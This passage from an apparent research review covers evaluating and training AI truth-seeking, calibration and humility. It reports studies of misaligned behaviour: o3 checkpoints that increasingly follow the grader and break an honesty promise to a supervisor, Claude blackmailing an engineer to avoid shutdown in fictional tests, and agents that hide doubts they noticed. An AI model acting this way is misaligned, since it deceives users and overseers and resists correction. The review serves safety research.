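A model can raise its accuracy by answering more questions, without gaining any new skill. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right. After training, it attempts all 100, gets the same 30 right and guesses 8 more correctly. Its accuracy rises from 30% to 38%, but its wrong answers rise from 30 to 62. Tu and colleagues therefore also compare models on the questions that both attempted. Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 factual questions unanswered and a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63, but their accuracy on the shared questions was similar, at 17.4% and 17.1% respectively.

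Reinforcement learning may not be to blame, however. A version trained only to imitate another model's reasoning left just 76 questions unanswered. DeepSeek-R1 abstained much less often than DeepSeek-V3, but it was also more accurate on shared questions (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated.

To check for contamination, Tu and colleagues used the same kind of partial-problem test that had pointed to memorized MATH-500 answers in Qwen. When given only the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of MATH-500 problems but none from a 2025 competition. However, the competition problems are much harder, and a good mathematician can sometimes guess how an easy problem ends, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

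Tu and colleagues also want researchers to repeat each evaluation with at least three random seeds and report the abstention rate with every accuracy figure. When a language model grades the answers, researchers should rescore them with differently worded grading prompts.

### Seven failures of truth-seeking

The broadest test of transfer comes from *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program for safety researchers. It divides failures of truth-seeking into seven kinds:

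- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- avoiding conclusions that might offend
- repeating common wisdom
- confirmation bias
- leaning toward the user's opinion while reasoning
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- writing too vaguely to be proved wrong

The researchers found promising measures for all but the last, then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. Outside the training distribution, training was useless or harmful in about half of the tests, and no method improved forecasting accuracy. This is close to what one would expect without any general transfer, because if training had no effect and the measures were noisy, about half of the results would be negative by chance.

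Only two pairs of measures showed significant transfer, each within a single subject. Training for consistency on conceptual questions made models less confused about them, and training for accurate forecasts made their beliefs about forecasting questions more consistent.

Reinforcement learning with a Brier reward improved forecasts on questions like the training ones. The model became better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, whereas supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse. The model also became less inclined to avoid conclusions that might offend. This improvement in one other trait is some evidence that forecast training teaches more than forecasting, but it is far from a general habit of weighing evidence.

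Another reward was the share of considerations in a human-written answer that the model also mentioned. If the human raised five and the model mentioned four of them, the reward was 0.8, regardless of what else the model wrote or concluded. This produced very large gains on other subjects and other measures. But the researchers had the impression that the model had become better at thinking of considerations and not obviously better at judging them. The reward doesn't penalize bad considerations, and language models graded several of the measures, so longer lists may simply have earned higher scores. Adding Brier training afterwards worked poorly, even though the two seem complementary.

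The study also found no correlation between forecasting accuracy and accuracy at judging academic papers when the researchers varied the models' instructions. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because the average Brier score on forecasts ranged only from about 0.215 to 0.235 across instructions, so noise could easily hide a real one.

### Predictable changes of mind

A tester can look for confirmation bias without knowing any right answers. The method relies on the martingale property, which means a sound reasoner's current probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. Someone who gives a claim a 60% probability but expects to raise it to 70% after further thought should already give it 70%.

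The earlier example of a claim with a 30% prior and a source that is right 80% of the time shows why. The source will support the claim with probability 0.38, which raises the claim's probability to 63%, or deny it with probability 0.62, which lowers the claim's probability to about 10%. The weighted average is 0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10%, or 30%, the same as the prior.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They recorded a model's probability before and after reasoning on many questions and fitted a straight line:

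change in probability = M × starting probability + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. Suppose a model starts four questions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and ends at 14%, 38%, 62% and 86%. Its estimates change by −6, −2, +2 and +6 points, so M is 0.2, which means the model has become surer of whatever it already leaned toward.

The researchers tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and decisions about whether a conference would accept a paper. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities from the models' written reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive, averaging 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. These effects are per reasoning step and can accumulate. Asking the models to think critically barely helped, as the average score across all setups was 0.072 with that instruction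 and 0.075 without it.

A model can reason well and still get a positive score. If its initial estimates are too cautious, so that claims it first rates 60% likely are true 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise those estimates on average. He and colleagues' best reply is that forecasts were less accurate in setups with larger scores. They acknowledge that they didn't show this link for paper decisions, though they suggest it elsewhere in the paper.

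For skepticism, a score of zero is even less informative. A model that ignores all evidence has an M of zero because it never changes its probabilities. A model that lowers its probability for every claim by 10 points also has an M of zero, because the shift affects only the constant. A tester should therefore report the constant too, and use the score alongside tests in which the evidence changes.

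He and colleagues didn't systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning, but their results include one suggestive pair of models. With step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, in all three subjects, both with no special instruction and when asked to think critically. But when two copies of the same model debated each other, R1 scored higher in four of the six comparisons. The step-by-step results could mean that reinforcement learning reduced confirmation bias, or that R1 spreads its reasoning over more steps, with a smaller change in each.

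### Agents that notice a conflict but don't report it

The matched design in the test plan has already proved useful for agents, which search and use tools over many steps. In October 2026, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested agents' epistemic humility, by which they mean recognizing uncertainty, acting on it and telling the user. They used three measures:

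- Identify: how well the agent's notes before its final answer distinguish questions with a conflict from those without one.
- Solve: how often an agent that noticed a problem made a new tool call and then finished, without exactly repeating any call.
- Escalate: how often the final response admitted uncertainty, among wrong answers to questions with a conflict.

In the controlled test, each question came with two passages that either agreed on the right answer or contradicted each other. Accuracy fell by more than 30 points for every agent with results:

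| Agent | Passages agree | Passages conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 58.4% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-Agent, 9B | 65.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-Agent, 27B | 60.0% | 6.5% |

The agents' scores clearly fell, but the drop is suspiciously large. If one of the two passages had the right answer, picking a passage at random would score about 50%. Scores below 7% may partly reflect strict marking, for example of answers that described both sides. The agents' modest scores when both passages agreed also suggest strict marking.

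Sun and colleagues also used long research tasks in which conflicts arose naturally. The questions with conflicts were different from those without, and scores were sometimes higher with conflicts and sometimes lower. On one benchmark, the 9B Qwen agent scored 63.6% with conflicts and 31.9% without them, probably more because the questions differed than because of the conflicts.

More accurate agents were generally less likely to admit uncertainty when they were wrong. Across combinations of agent and dataset, the fitted Escalate rate fell from about 38% at low accuracy to under 10% at high accuracy. Agents sometimes noticed a conflict but didn't mention it in their answers. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 90.0% on Identify in one benchmark, yet its wrong answers often didn't mention the doubt.

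A short prompt addition asking agents to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts made admissions much more common. On one set of research questions, GPT-5's Escalate rate rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. If we treat accuracy as the share of right answers, wrong answers without any warning fell from about 69 to about 30 per 100 questions, while right answers fell by about 7, a trade many users would accept.

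But neither Identify nor Escalate can rule out that an agent is doubting everything. Identify uses F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of conflicts flagged. Suppose 100 questions have conflicts and 100 don't. An agent that flags 60 of the questions with conflicts and 20 of those without has an F1 of 0.67, and so does an agent that flags all 200. Escalate counts only wrong answers, so an agent that adds a warning to every response scores 100%. A tester should also report how often the agent adds warnings to right answers. Without that figure, we can't tell whether GPT-5's improvement is the same general shift toward caution that SeekBench found in trained search agents.

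### Answering for the grader

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model does what it thinks the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research. They tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, without safety training, and found that reward-seeking grew during the run.

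The researchers trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because a model told directly what the grader rewarded might disbelieve the claim or recognize a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a behavior that users or OpenAI's leadership disliked, and in the other's, the preferences were reversed. A model that serves its users or developers should follow their preferences in both cases, whereas a reward-seeker will follow the grader's.

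The documents need to contrast the parties' preferences, because in preliminary experiments with documents about only one party's preferences, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. With the contrast, the method correctly identified whom three models had been trained to please.

In the most worrying test, a model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

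| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Its choices between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more sensitive to the invented documents. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

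The evidence comes mainly from coding, and the o3 trend comes from a single run, so it doesn't establish that RLVR always has this effect. The effect is still a serious concern for skepticism, because a model might report careful probabilities in tests when it expects a grader to reward them, then behave differently when it expects no grading. Højmark and colleagues' method could check for this by teaching one copy of the model that graders reward rejecting claims while users want accurate probabilities, and teaching another copy the reverse. If the first copy rejects many more claims than the second, the model's skepticism depends on what it expects graders to reward.

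### Training on reasons and character

Habits may carry over better if the model learns the reasons for them. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this with ethical conduct in *Teaching Claude Why*. They placed Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by wrongdoing, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. The model trained on these conversations also did best overall on a broader automated audit, on which training with test-like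 examples hadn't improved results.

The advice had to be good for the training to work. In the last step of preparing it, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehavior rate after training was 19%, nearly as high as before.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvements from the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The researchers don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Similarly, the benefits of training on good explanations of skepticism might not survive a reward that favors calling everything false.

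A comparable experiment for skepticism would train a model to explain to users why one study deserves more weight than another, then test the model's own judgments on unfamiliar subjects. The gains could be smaller than in ethics, because Claude probably already knew that blackmail was wrong, whereas a model that can't recognize a weak trial needs knowledge as well as reasons.

Anthropic's later assessment is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it riskier to judge a habit by reading the model's reasoning, and strengthens the case for changing the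 evidence and checking how the answer changes.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had more success with transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents to develop training methods for ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, working on one failure at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that wasn't used during development, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

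This result is compatible with the poor transfer in the truth-seeking study. Chen and colleagues tested whether a remedy for deception reduces deception in new settings, while the truth-seeking study mostly tested whether training against one failure reduces another. A trainer would therefore do better to train source weighing, calibration and abstention separately, each on varied subjects, than to train one and expect the others to improve.
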